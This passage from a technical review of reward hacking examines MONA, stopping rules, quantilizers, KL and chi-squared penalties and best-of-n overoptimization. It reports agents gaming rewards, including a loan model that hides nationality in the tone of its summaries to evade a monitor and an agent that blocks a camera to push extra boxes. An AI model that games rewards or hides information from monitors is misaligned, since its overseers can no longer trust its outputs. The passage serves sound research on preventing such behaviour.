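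We can use the scoring rules to estimate how much the agent gains by repeating one test. A correct test scores 1, and a test with a valid input but the wrong answer scores 0.3. The overall test score has a tenth of the weight of the code's score. Leaving aside small terms for length and formatting, ten copies of a correct test earn 0.1, while ten varied tests with one wrong answer earn 0.093. If the code passes all ten copies but only 70 percent of the varied tests, the copies earn 1.1 over both steps and the varied tests earn 0.793, an advantage of 0.307 for the copies. Under MONA, only the first step counts when the agent learns to write tests, so the advantage shrinks to 0.007. An exact optimizer would still choose the copies, but the trained agent kept writing varied tests.

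In the second environment, a model summarizes a loan application, then decides from the summary alone whether to accept the application. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and it used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

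The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the final rate of reward hacking was 91.5 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0 percent with MONA. The final rate of intended behaviour with MONA was 99.9 percent.

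### Horizon or approval?

MONA can change the optimizer by shortening its horizon and the reward by adding approval. The Camera Dropbox figures above reflect both changes, but other comparisons separate them.

| Environment | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and loans | Rewards for each step | Horizon | Only the full horizon produced multi-step hacking |
| Camera Dropbox | Accurate approval | Horizon | Hacking became more common as the horizon grew |
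| Camera Dropbox | Horizon | No approval | The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task |
| Loans | One-step horizon | Approval based on outcomes | Hacking returned |

The coding and loan experiments give the clearest evidence of the horizon's effect, because both training methods used exactly the same rewards. (In these two environments, the reward for the first step served as the approval.) An accident in one loan experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. Reversing this part of the reward made little difference, while shortening the horizon prevented the hack.

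Approval mainly makes a short-sighted agent competent, but it can also undo the protection that short-sightedness gives, because foresight can come from the reward as well as from the optimizer. In the last comparison, the approval for a summary came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy. At the extreme, an overseer could calculate approval from everything that happens later, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the highest return achievable after the action, one-step optimization finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon.

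A limited agent may also avoid hacking only because it is incompetent. Heath replaced the accurate approval in Camera Dropbox with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designer wanted only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might have produced either competence or hacking.

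Even when MONA works, the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but suggested it for future systems whose reward hacks people might be unable to detect.

### Replacing the optimizer with a policy set

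Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the "effective search space of policies" available to an agent. This suggests a way to define alignment without the optimizer. We could say that a reward is safe on a small policy set and unsafe on a larger one, rather than safe under a weak optimizer and unsafe under a strong one. Alignment would then depend on the reward, the environment and the policy set, as hackability does in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

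Restricting the set of available policies represents hard limits well. If an agent can choose only coarse accelerations, its policy set excludes policies that use finer ones. Wahi gives the example of an agent that can't copy the stored answers to a test because it can't read them, whatever its training rewards. Wahi also proves that if one policy set contains another, the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates the true reward is at least as high in the larger set.

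The restatement seems to work even for best-of-n sampling. Suppose a user of the original four-answer proxy may draw at most 13 answers, and each number of draws from 1 to 13 counts as a separate policy. Proxy reward and true reward both rise with every draw up to 13, so they rank these 13 policies in the same order. If the user may draw 14, the new policy has more proxy reward but less true reward than best-of-13, and the proxy becomes hackable. This fits the theorem that imperfect proxies can be unhackable on finite policy sets.

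But to list those 13 policies, we had to know the sampling method, the model's starting probabilities and the proxy itself. A different proxy would select different answers, giving a different set. The policy set therefore doesn't describe the agent independently of the reward, and we can't use it to compare two proxies on equal terms. The set of everything the model could produce doesn't depend on the proxy, but it includes D even if the user draws only one answer, so we can't use it to explain why 13 draws help and 1,000 do harm.

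A policy set also doesn't specify how likely each policy is. As Wahi notes, a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so almost nothing is strictly out of reach. Suppose we keep the original four-answer proxy but swap the starting probabilities of C and D, so that the model gives D with probability 0.199. The possible answers, rewards and sampling method are unchanged, but 13 draws now return D about 94 percent of the time instead of 1.3 percent, and the mean true reward falls from 1.79 to −9.38.

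Trained models can also be more capable of hacking a reward than their behaviour shows. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that models trained to follow instructions showed stronger signs of understanding the evaluator than their base models did. For Llama 3, the measure rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking that this understanding made possible.

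The order in which training finds policies also matters. In Riverraid, the true reward rose and then fell during training, although the network could represent the same policies throughout. In the loan environment, ordinary training first found a hack that also worked when a fixed copy of the original model made the decisions. Later, the agent found a better hack that relied on its own ability to decode the summary, so someone who stopped training early would have seen only the first hack.

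Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train a Camera Dropbox agent that started from a policy of always blocking the camera. The agent gave up the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. The policy set can't explain this result, because the hack was available to the agent from the start. One could explain it as optimization of a different objective, with a one-step horizon and added approval, but that explanation doesn't involve the policy set.

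A longer horizon also doesn't work like a larger policy set. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible return, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. We can reproduce this with two paths that are open to both agents. The first has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second has rewards of 0, 9 and −100. The agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with 0 and takes the first path. The agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second.

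Skalse and colleagues accordingly list restricting the policy set and controlling optimization as separate ways to prevent reward hacking. A defender of the restatement could add to the policy set each policy's probability and the order in which training reaches the policies, but this would amount to describing the optimizer. The defender could instead limit the set to the policies that training produces, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do with their set of two. The designer would then have to run the optimizer to find out which policies belong in the set.

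## How strongly the reward is optimized

Since a policy set can't represent how strongly someone optimizes a proxy, several researchers limit the strength of optimization directly. They start from a common pattern in which the true return rises, peaks and then falls as optimization gets stronger. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. With an explanation of the fall, a designer might know how strongly they can safely optimize a given proxy.

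### Why the true return turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. Each policy's visit counts can be plotted as a point, and the points for all policies form a solid. Each reward function has a direction in this solid along which its return increases fastest. They find this direction by taking the list of the reward's values and removing the part that can't affect how it ranks policies, as the STARC metrics do. The angle between two rewards' directions measures how much the rewards disagree. At 0° they rank all policies the same way, at 90° they are unrelated, and at 180° they rank policies in opposite orders.

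Steepest ascent is an idealized optimizer that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. From a point inside the solid, it first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and true reward is below 90°, this also raises the true return. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, where the visit count of some action is zero and can't fall further. The path then turns to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

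Suppose a model can give three answers, F, G and H. Their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. The visit counts are the answers' probabilities, so the solid is a triangle with a corner for each answer. At first, the model gives all three equally often.

| Point on the path | F | G | H | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
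| Edge of the triangle | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average proxy reward is 5/3. Steepest ascent changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward is from the average, so F loses 5 parts while G gains 1 and H gains 4. F scores poorly under both rewards, so both returns rise. Once F is gone, the only way to increase the proxy return is to replace G with H, which has a lower true reward.

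Once the path reaches a face, the true return can fall along it only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line pointing straight out of the face. In the example, these angles are about 38° and 19°. A proxy closer to the true reward is therefore safer, and a face that the path hits almost head-on is more dangerous.

The risk of lowering the true reward also grows along the path, because steepest ascent never gains proxy return faster on a later stretch than on an earlier one. If a later stretch were steeper, a straight line cutting the corner would have been steeper than the earlier stretch, and the optimizer would have taken it. As the gains slow, the direction of travel turns further from the proxy reward's direction, so it can point more strongly against the true reward.

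Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path, but best-of-n sampling can behave differently. The angle between the four-answer proxy and its true reward is about 132°, so steepest ascent would lower the true return from the first step, whereas best-of-n sampling raises it for the first dozen draws. Steepest ascent increases D's probability as fast as it reduces A's, while best-of-n sampling is unlikely to draw answers that the model rarely gives.

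### How often the true return falls

To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and gradually blended it into the other to make ten proxies, ranging from close copies of the true reward to nearly unrelated rewards. They optimized each proxy at 27 strengths, using two methods. One adds a bonus for random behaviour and gradually weakens it. The other chooses actions with probabilities that depend more and more sharply on their long-term value.

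This produced 30,400 data points, apparently one for each pairing of proxy and method. The true return fell after its peak in 19.3 percent of them. In the other 80.7 percent, about 24,500 cases, optimizing as hard as possible did no worse than stopping earlier. Nearly all of these proxies would fail the ranking standard, so most rejections based on it would be unnecessary for these optimizers.

The 19.3 percent includes falls of any size, and small ones were the most common. It also depends on the mixture of proxies the experimenters chose, so it isn't an estimate for rewards that people write or learn from data. A proxy that causes no fall may still leave the policy far from the best true return.

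Further experiments fit the geometric explanation. Falls tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was larger, and the peak tended to come later when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The number of states made no clear difference. Agents that gave less weight to the future had smaller falls, as the MONA experiments would suggest, but the correlation was only about 0.07.

### Stopping in time

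The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Some reward within that angle can lose return on the next step only if the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues express this as a test that uses only the proxy. The optimizer should stop as soon as

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ · ‖proxy‖.

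Distance is the straight-line distance between the two policies' visit counts, and ‖proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's list of values after removing the irrelevant part. In the three-answer example, the right-hand side is about 1.34. The proxy gain per unit of distance is above this value on the way to the edge (2.16) and below it along the edge (0.71), so the rule stops optimization at the edge, where the true return peaks at 2.4.

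If θ is a correct bound, the true return never falls before the optimizer stops. For an optimizer whose gains slow as described above, the stopping point also gives the best worst-case true return on the path. Other optimizers may stop at a poor point, but the true return still doesn't fall before they stop. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. In the three-answer example, if the proxy were exactly right but the designer knew only that the angle was at most 38°, the rule would still stop at 2.6 instead of 3. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 percent in the random environments to about 44 percent in grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most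 of the loss there. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential.

A designer can recover some of this loss by learning more about the true reward each time optimization stops. Better information gives a better proxy and a smaller θ, so optimization can continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the optimal policy for the true reward if the bound on the angle eventually shrinks to zero. Each round requires new evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgments.

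### Errors with heavy tails

For language models, the usual limit on strength is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Training then maximizes

mean proxy reward − β · KL,

where a larger β means weaker optimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this helps depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

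If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One such policy raises the total probability of all responses with proxy reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased, and with a heavy tail this product shrinks to zero as t grows.

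The table uses c = 10. The starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ under the light tail.

| Threshold t | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row the average proxy reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one. With the heavy tail, the designer can make the KL divergence negligible by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6 nats.

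If the extreme scores come from errors unrelated to the true reward, the chosen responses are only average, and the true return doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimization does no damage. Their theorem shows only that policies with this result exist, and they say the actual outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Light-tailed errors are harmless in this sense if they are also independent of the true reward. Suppose that under the starting model the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The best policy for a given β multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy reward/β). This raises the average true reward by 4/β and the average error by 1/β, so four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward is true reward, however weak the penalty. The average true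 reward rises by 4 at β = 1, with a KL divergence of 2.5, and by 8 at β = 0.5, with a KL divergence of 10.

Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 draws. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it peaked between a hundred and a thousand draws, then declined. The most extreme distribution they tried gave almost no improvement at any number of draws. With few draws, the selected sample usually combines a good true reward with a moderately favourable error. With enough draws, one sample has such a large error that it is selected regardless of its true reward. The true reward can therefore rise and then fall even when the proxy's errors don't conflict with it.

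Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors (normal, with a variance of 4) only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and they are light-tailed. But the highest proxy scores almost always come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward no higher than 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but among the mediocre responses, those close to 1 reach an extreme score most easily.)

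The evidence on real reward models suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, including Starling 7B, whose scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model were roughly normal. They then searched for sequences of words with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every sequence, so a few extreme scores may still exist. If the tails are light, the falls that researchers have measured when optimizing language models need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

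Adding a bonus for the word "the" to a reward model produced the heavy-tailed case artificially. Although the training program adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5, the proxy reward passed a billion and the model's responses filled with "the". Capping the rewards would have prevented this, but a cap can misrepresent what the designer wants, for instance when a trading program's real profits and losses are heavy-tailed.

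### Limiting how much more likely an action becomes

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy at t = 1,000 makes some responses ten million times as likely as before, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 workshop paper, directly limits how many times as likely a response can become. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the method starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a human would be likely to do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

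Suppose each action a has an unknown cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer takes the action with at most 1/q times its base probability p(a), so

expected cost ≤ Σₐ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

If human traders would crash a market once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would crash it at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions cause crashes. MIRI notes that quantilizing gives the highest expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee.

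A 0.2-quantilizer applied to the four answers returns C 99.5 percent of the time and D otherwise, for a mean true reward of 1.94. A 0.001-quantilizer always returns D. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Its expected cost is at most n times the model's, because the cost of the answer it keeps can't exceed the total cost of all n answers.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result for proxy rewards. If the proxy never underestimates the true reward, and overestimates it by k on average under the base distribution, the quantilizer's true return is at least its proxy return minus k/q. If the proxy can also underestimate the true reward by any amount, the guarantee no longer holds, and only imitating the base distribution is safe. For example, half of the base actions might have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half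 a hidden harm of 100. The errors average zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer that selects the harmful half loses 100.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. One was a pinball game in which the agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy, and the quantilizers achieved more true reward. But a quantilizer did substantially better than imitating the demonstrations in only one game, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee. The program imitated the best demonstrations only approximately, which may have cancelled out the gain from selecting them.

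Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further, as MIRI acknowledges. With q = 0.1, an agent can make each action at most 10 times as likely, but over six separate decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely. The bound on each decision therefore gives little protection if the harm comes from the whole sequence.

### Correlation under a starting policy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee for sequences of decisions. They define reward hacking as getting a lower true return than the base policy, so the guarantee is a lower bound on the improvement over that policy.

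Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there. Scale the visit counts of each policy to add up to 1, and the returns with them. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the new visit counts μ with the base policy's counts μ₀:

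χ² = Σₛₐ (μ(s,a) − μ₀(s,a))² / μ₀(s,a).

To derive this term, the proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and defines the mismatch as the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward. Under the base policy, the mismatch has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the mismatch's mean only by changing the visit counts, and the increase is the sum of each change in count times the mismatch there. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, this increase is at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². The rest of the proxy gain is r times the rescaled true gain.

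The bound works well for the four-answer proxy, whose correlation with the true reward is about 0.88. For 13 draws, it guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.68, and the actual rise is 1.10. It guarantees some improvement for up to 109 draws, and the actual improvement lasts until 115.

But a designer has to estimate r, which is difficult when disasters are rare. A sample of 500 answers from the starting model has a 61 percent chance of not containing D. If D is missing, the proxy matches the true reward perfectly on that sample, so the designer would estimate r = 1 and conclude that there is no need to restrain the optimizer.

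Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare events than KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed table, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the threshold rises from a thousand to a million, while chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. A limit on chi-squared divergence would exclude both policies.

The bound also differs from the usual penalty by comparing visit counts instead of the probabilities of actions in each state. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to very different states. In the diabetes simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true reward and made the proxy penalize the cost of insulin, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and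 colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a similar lower bound in general. For a language model that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

They tested these penalties in the five environments where they had tested their definition. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

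| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The chi-squared penalty on visit counts beat the base policy in every environment. Comparing visit counts mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on how often the agent visited each state did best, at −10.24. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the most true reward for each method. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theoretically recommended strength is σ̃ · √(1 − r²), but calculating it again requires knowing r.

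The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. Maximizing the bound would still prevent hacking there, because the base policy scores zero on it.

### What the guarantees certify

Each of these results certifies an imperfect proxy only for a given starting policy, and most also require a limit on how far optimization goes.

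| Result | What the designer must know about the proxy | Role of the starting policy | Limit on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Its angle to the true reward is at most θ | True return doesn't fall below its level | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
| Quantilizer | It overestimates by k on average, and never underestimates | Supplies the actions and their probabilities | The fraction q |
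| Correlation bound | Its correlation with the true reward is r | Determines r and serves as the baseline | Chi-squared divergence |
| KL penalty with light tails | Its errors are independent of the true reward | Determines the distribution of errors | None |

The first column of requirements comes closest to describing the reward alone. The angle θ depends only on the two rewards and the environment, so a designer could state it without naming an optimizer. But to learn whether using the proxy will do harm, the designer has to combine θ with a path and a stopping point. The correlation r and the average overestimate k can change even when both rewards stay the same. For example, swapping the starting probabilities of C and D changes the four-answer proxy's correlation from 0.88 to −0.88.

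In the three worst-case results, the limit on optimization strength disappears only if the proxy is essentially perfect. When θ is zero, the stopping rule never stops the optimizer early. When r is 1 or k is zero, there is no penalty, because the proxy has no relevant errors on anything the starting policy does. This agrees with Skalse and colleagues' theorem about unhackable rewards.

The exception is Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors, which allows an imperfect proxy and any strength of optimization. It requires that the errors be independent of the true reward and that the true reward have no upper limit, and it covers only the best policy under a KL penalty. Another policy with the same KL divergence could concentrate on responses with large errors and gain no true reward, so even this guarantee depends on which policy the optimizer produces at a given divergence.

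## By what method the reward is optimized

Two methods that optimize a proxy reward equally strongly can still produce different results. Whether they do depends partly on the measure of strength, and in some cases no measure makes the methods agree, because they converge on different policies. A designer therefore can't always approve a proxy "up to 5 nats of KL divergence" and let engineers choose the algorithm.

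### Equal divergence or equal proxy reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an influential 2022 paper, compared best-of-n sampling with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a language model's weights in many small steps. The researchers used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized each proxy with both methods, starting from the same language model.

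Both methods raised the gold reward and then lowered it, but along different curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward was approximately

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early benefit of optimization and β describes how fast overoptimization erodes it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The usual formula for KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and 10.0 nats for 60,000.

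Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.4 for both methods, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats and reinforcement learning at about 20. The real coefficients differ between methods, but in the experiments reinforcement learning still needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and then to reduce it.

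One reason is that best-of-n stays close to the starting model, with a KL divergence from it that grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence may be unrelated to either reward. Suppose a model uses British and American spelling equally often, and neither reward depends on spelling. If training makes it use only British spelling, the KL divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats, without changing either return. The paper concludes that KL divergence is a good measure of how strongly a given method has optimized, but a bad way to compare methods.

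Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked at a higher level than with best-of-n.

A procedure that selects responses only by their proxy scores shows why methods look more alike on this measure. Its true return is the mean true reward at each score, averaged over the scores it selects. The paper proves that this mean is a straight-line function of the score if the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, as in the previous section's example of light-tailed errors. Under these conditions, all procedures that select by score alone have the same true return at the same proxy return, whatever their KL divergence.

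If the relationship isn't linear, the spread of the selected scores also matters. Reinforcement learning can also differ by making some responses more common than others with the same score.

For a single prompt, the gold reward of the selected answer can fluctuate a lot as n grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a lower gold score. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

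The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks often exploited the proxy more. However, the language model experiment compared only two sizes.

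A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was similar to that of stopping training early, though the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How far the data can take any method

Aouad and colleagues revisited this question in September 2026 and gave the best recent evidence that the optimization method matters little. They asked how much true reward a policy can gain if the designer has M comparisons between responses and a KL budget of K.

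In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. They prove that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K comes from a standard inequality, which says that for every positive number t,

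gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The first term accounts for how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and the second for the spread of the normal distribution. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The designer knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing any of them gains nothing on average. At best, a policy chooses the response with the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, which is around σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

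The limit from the data therefore rises slowly with more comparisons. If p were 1, it would be 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, an increase of only 37 percent for 500 times as much data. A designer can get close to the limit by comparing every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of that group.

The bound applies to every policy within the budget, regardless of which algorithm found it. But it only limits the best possible gain, and a particular method may achieve much less or make things worse.

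To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They optimized each proxy by best-of-n and by policy tilting, the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. As in the previous section, tilting weights responses by e^(λ · proxy reward), with λ = 1/β. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength, then checked whether these peaks grew in proportion to √(log M). The table shows R², the share of the variation the fitted curve explains.

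| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in about a third of cases. Growth proportional to M fitted much worse than the predicted form, with an R² of 0.571 for best-of-n on the smallest proxy with exact labels. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well as the predicted form in the same setting, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy.

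The two columns are very similar, but they provide limited evidence about the effect of method. Each fit has its own intercept and slope, so two methods can follow the same law and still reach different levels of gold reward. Both methods also used the same 8,192 responses per prompt and the same scores. Tilting only reweighted these responses, and neither method trained a policy. Aouad and colleagues list policy training as future work, so their results don't yet extend the law to algorithms like PPO.

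### Ranks and scores

A theoretical result from Khalaf and colleagues helps explain the similarity. They introduce best-of-Poisson sampling, which is best-of-n with n set to one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy's scores are uniformly distributed under the starting model, best-of-Poisson is almost the same as tilting, and their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats when the two have the same expected proxy reward.

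A designer can make any proxy satisfy the assumption of uniform scores by replacing each score with its percentile, but this discards the distances between scores. Best-of-n doesn't use those distances, because it only picks the highest-ranked answer, but ordinary tilting does.

The four-answer proxy, which scores the rare and harmful answer D highest, shows how much the optimization method can matter. The table compares best-of-13 sampling with tilting, first at equal proxy reward and then at equal KL divergence.

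| Method | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence | Probability of D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 13 | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| Tilting, same proxy reward | 1.96 | 1.33 | 0.063 | 1.14 |
| Tilting, same KL divergence | 1.98 | 1.38 | 0.069 | 1.07 |

The method matters on both measures here. Best-of-13 can make D at most 13 times as likely as before. Tilting makes it 63 times as likely in the second row, because D's proxy reward is one point above C's. If D's proxy reward were 2.1 instead of 3, the ranking and the best-of-13 result would stay the same, but tilting with the same λ would return D only 0.6 percent of the time, for a mean true reward of 1.82. Tilting by percentile, with strength matched to best-of-13, gives a mean true reward of 1.77, close to the best-of-13 result, as expected from Khalaf and colleagues' result.

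Khalaf and colleagues also claim in their Theorem 1 that with all three methods, best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and tilting, the true return either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once as optimization gets stronger. If this is true, a designer who saw the true return start to fall would know that further optimization couldn't help.

But the theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. We can add answer E from an earlier section, which has a proxy reward of 4 and a true reward of 5, and give it a starting probability of one in a million, subtracted from C's. Under best-of-n, the mean true reward is then 0.69 for one draw, 1.79 for 13, −9.85 for 10,000 and 5.00 for ten million, so it changes direction twice. The claim holds for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

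### Changing the selection rule

Other researchers accept that the proxy is flawed and ask whether a better selection rule can get more from it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the proxy's quality by ε², its mean squared error on responses from the starting model. They measure a policy's coverage by

C = the average, over the policy's responses, of (new probability ÷ starting probability).

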